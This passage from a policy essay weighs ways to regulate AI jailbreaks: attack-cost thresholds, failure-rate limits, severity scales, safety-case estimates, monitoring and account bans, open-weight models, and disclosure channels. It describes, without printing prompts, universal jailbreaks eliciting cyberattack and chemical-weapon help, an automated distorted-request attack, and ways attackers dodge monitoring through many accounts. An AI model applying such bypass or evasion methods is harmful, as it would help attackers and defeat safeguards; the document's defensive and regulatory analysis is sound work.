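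A duty to fix known bypasses is realistic, since Anthropic had a fix within 18 days of the order. But the new classifier targeted one technique, so its success doesn't show how many others remain. And if every bypass meant a withdrawal, anyone who found a trivial one could take a model offline. A better rule would match the response to the risk, which requires a way to measure that risk.

| Requirement | What it measures | Who measures it |
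|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost of attack | The money or time needed to find a universal jailbreak | Outside testers such as FAR.AI |
| Maximum failure rate | The chance that an attempt produces a violation | Developers and outside testers such as Gray Swan |
| Severity scale | What a known jailbreak lets an attacker do | Mostly the developer, so far |
| Safety case | The expected harm from misuse of the whole service | The developer, ideally with outside review |

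### A minimum cost of attack

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is an early attempt at a requirement of this kind. According to Timm and colleagues, a model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack built from a set list of techniques can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies have already deployed and publicly described. The standard leaves out many kinds of attack, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

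A regulator could require that a search costing, say, $10,000 find no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI has already estimated such costs, with figures ranging from $58 to over $14,000. A tester can check this requirement by spending the money, but nobody can check a claim about every possible input that way.

The result depends heavily on how the tester searches. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 around the end of June, but CNAS reports that UK AISI had found one in April after six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak in between. GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by August 3, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A cost requirement should therefore include attackers who adapt, even though they are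 more expensive to hire.

Finding a jailbreak can also cost much more than using one. If someone spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost is $14 per person. A cost of $14,000 might stop a teenager, but not a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal gang that expects to make a million dollars.

Critics can also object that any fixed threshold becomes less protective as search gets cheaper. If the price of automated search fell tenfold each year, a $14,000 attack would cost $14 after three years, even if the model didn't change. Testers can repeat the test with current tools, and FAR.AI plans to update its standard. Cheaper search also helps developers find weaknesses before attackers do. These measures help only if the developer can keep improving the safeguards. The threshold will last longer if it includes costs that don't fall with the price of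 computing, such as getting a new account after every ban.

### A maximum failure rate

Gray Swan publishes the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt, for 54 models in chemistry and 54 in biology. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. But these figures are averages over the attacks Gray Swan tried, so they don't put an upper limit on how often a new attack could succeed.

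A requirement also has to specify a number of tries, because small chances add up. To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 tries below 1%, a developer would need a violation rate of about one in a million per try. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a violation, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

A limit on failures has to come with a limit on refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both, using four public tests and one of its own that uses common jailbreak techniques. A combined score is convenient for buyers, but good results in one area can hide a serious weakness in another. The research organisation GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sensibly recommends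 reporting results separately for each type of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms.

### Severity scales

The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger because some bypasses reach only harmless material. Anthropic deliberately makes its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and a minor jailbreak may reach only material in that margin. A rule against all bypasses would therefore discourage wide safety margins, since blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to break the rule.

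Software engineers already rate the severity of security flaws with a scale called CVSS. Anthropic's draft for jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
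2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
4. How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

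In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compares the system to CVSS and says it rates the capability gained, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. CNAS proposes that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Its scale would also account for whether a jailbreak works for one message, a long conversation or an agent carrying out a long task.

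The Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are correct. If Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities that no other model could find, the rating might have been high. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons that Anthropic made itself. Under CNAS's proposal, officials would have checked those comparisons before deciding what to do.

Anthropic illustrates the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If the model did the same thing today, the score would be zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

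This is the right way to estimate what one more jailbreak gives an attacker, but it can lower standards across the industry. Once one weakly protected model offers some kind of dangerous help, jailbreaks that get the same help from other models score lower. Each company could then say that jailbreaks of its own models add little, even as dangerous help became available from more and more models.

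A severity scale also covers only the jailbreaks people have found, so an untested model has no bad scores. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak than whether to release a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers have an incentive to understate severity when scoring jailbreaks, and usually don't publish their criteria. They propose letting independent experts hear appeals, and publishing how often developers overrule those experts.

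### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that turns the effort of red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, into an estimate of the risk from misuse. A very simple version would be

extra attacks per year = A × b × u.

Here A is the number of people who would try to misuse the model in a year, b is the share of them who get past its safeguards before giving up or losing access, and u is how much the model's help then increases each one's chance of carrying out an attack.

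Suppose red-teamers need about 100 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that 1% of 1,000 potential attackers would persist long enough to find one. If the model's help then raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point, the expected number of extra attacks is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year.

A regulator could compare this with a limit that depends on how much harm each attack would do. This comparison addresses what people care about, and the other measurements can contribute to it. For example, the effort needed to find a jailbreak helps to estimate b, and a severity score gives some information about u.

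But red-teaming gives evidence only about b. The developer has to estimate A and u from expert judgment and what is known about past attackers, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. The estimate of b can also become outdated overnight. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak and 80% of the potential attackers use it, the expected number rises from 0.1 to 8 a year.

Outside review is important because the developer usually writes the safety case and wants to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a limit set in advance, a developer could call the risk acceptable however high it turned out to be.

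The GovAI report adds that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model itself and don't cover others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also recommends separately assessing each way a company offers a model, since safeguards can differ between platforms. For example, a single verdict on the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been right for at most one of them.

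### Catching attackers before they succeed

An attacker who needs 10,000 tries leaves a lot of evidence. Suppose each try has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the developer bans an account after about 20 suspicious requests. The attacker then has a 0.2% chance of finding a violation with each account, and needs about 500 accounts on average, whereas one would be enough without bans.

Monitoring therefore makes a moderate failure rate much more useful. Keeping an attacker's chance of success over 10,000 tries below 1% requires a failure rate of one in a million. If the developer can reliably stop each attacker after 20 tries, one in 2,000 is enough. But if the limit applies only to each account, an attacker with 500 accounts can still make 10,000 tries. Identity checks, and monitoring that connects related accounts, make it harder to get around the limit this way.

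Anthropic combined its filters on Fable 5 with monitoring and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it says had real commercial costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes combining filters with monitoring. Monitoring should be especially useful against the automated attack that UK AISI announced in February. According to CNAS, the attack sends many distorted versions of harmful requests, measures the share that get through, and tries to increase it. One such request might look like nonsense, but thousands from related accounts would be suspicious.

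Fast patching also reduces the damage from a jailbreak that monitoring misses or that somebody publishes. In the safety case example, a leaked jailbreak raised the expected number of extra attacks to 8 a year. If the developer blocks it within four days, the leak adds about 0.09 attacks, assuming attackers are spread evenly over the year. Some attackers would probably rush to use it before the fix, so the true figure might be higher.

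Neither measure helps if the attacker needs only one reply. Someone who copies a published jailbreak may succeed on the first try, and a ban afterwards doesn't take back the answer. Attackers could also practise on requests that look harmless, leaving fewer signs for a monitor to detect. Developers that rely on bans will also sometimes ban security researchers and other legitimate users.

### Models that anyone can download

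For open-weight models, these defences mostly disappear. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can make 10,000 tries without an account and without anyone seeing them. The developer can't ban that person or repair the copy, so a jailbreak that works once will keep working on that copy. A cost threshold for such a model would have to allow for all the improvements in search that might come while the model is still useful to attackers.

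FAR.AI's own work shows how easy this is. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the forbidden requests for their tests, and chose open-weight models to rate some of them because closed models often refused. A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards, and decide before release whether that is acceptable. The developer could still remove dangerous knowledge during training, but it couldn't rely on filters or monitoring.

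Hosting a model doesn't help if the company fails to use the control this gives it. *Security Stress Test* reports that the old public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also worked through its online service, so the company had neither fixed the weakness in the new release nor blocked the jailbreak with a filter.

### Telling developers about jailbreaks

Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, and researchers often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete channel for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but participants must sign agreements that can keep them from ever discussing their findings. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security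 flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google has said that a reporting programme isn't the right solution for such problems because they need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The quick fix for Fable 5 supports their view, at least for narrow techniques.

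Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public while it still works, but permanent secrecy hides how often safeguards fail and may prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. In software security, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has offered a compromise since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, helps the affected companies fix them and then publishes the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks, which would alert all affected developers and the government at the same time and publish how long each fix took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

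After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a channel where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a secrecy agreement. They can publish after agreeing on the timing and can warn other affected companies, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same kind of channel for biological and other risks.

Reports to a developer, to the government and to other companies serve different purposes. Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing can produce rules that serve none of them well. In the Fable 5 dispute, a report that could have led to a technical fix became the basis for an export ban. Anthropic says the letter imposing the ban gave no specific details of the concern. With a process like the one CNAS proposes, officials could have sent Anthropic the full report, tested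 the same technique on other models and set a deadline, keeping a shutdown in reserve.

### When one success may be too many

The most serious objection to all these standards is that they allow some attacks to succeed. This may be tolerable for stolen passwords, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. If a model added a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that killed ten million, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, even though decades would probably pass without an incident. A cost threshold of $14,000 looks far too low for a risk of that size.

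One reply is that a jailbreak is only one step in an attack. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to avoid the police. Governments can make the other steps harder too. CNAS suggests, for example, that if jailbreaks make cyberattacks easier, the government should help protect the systems most likely to be attacked. This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as a catastrophe, but it gets weaker as models become able to help with more steps.

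Another reply is that a rule against all violations wouldn't remove the risk either, because nobody can show that a model meets it. If even a small chance of a harmful request getting through is unacceptable, the developer has to keep the dangerous ability away from the public instead of relying on safeguards to block every request for it. The developer could remove the knowledge from the model as far as possible, or give the ability only to vetted users. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted users, though Fable 5 still had the same abilities behind its filters. The GovAI report recommends similar access for vetted biology researchers, so that strict public safeguards don't block useful science. Vetted users can still misuse a model or have their accounts stolen, so the report recommends extra oversight for anyone who gets a model with looser restrictions.
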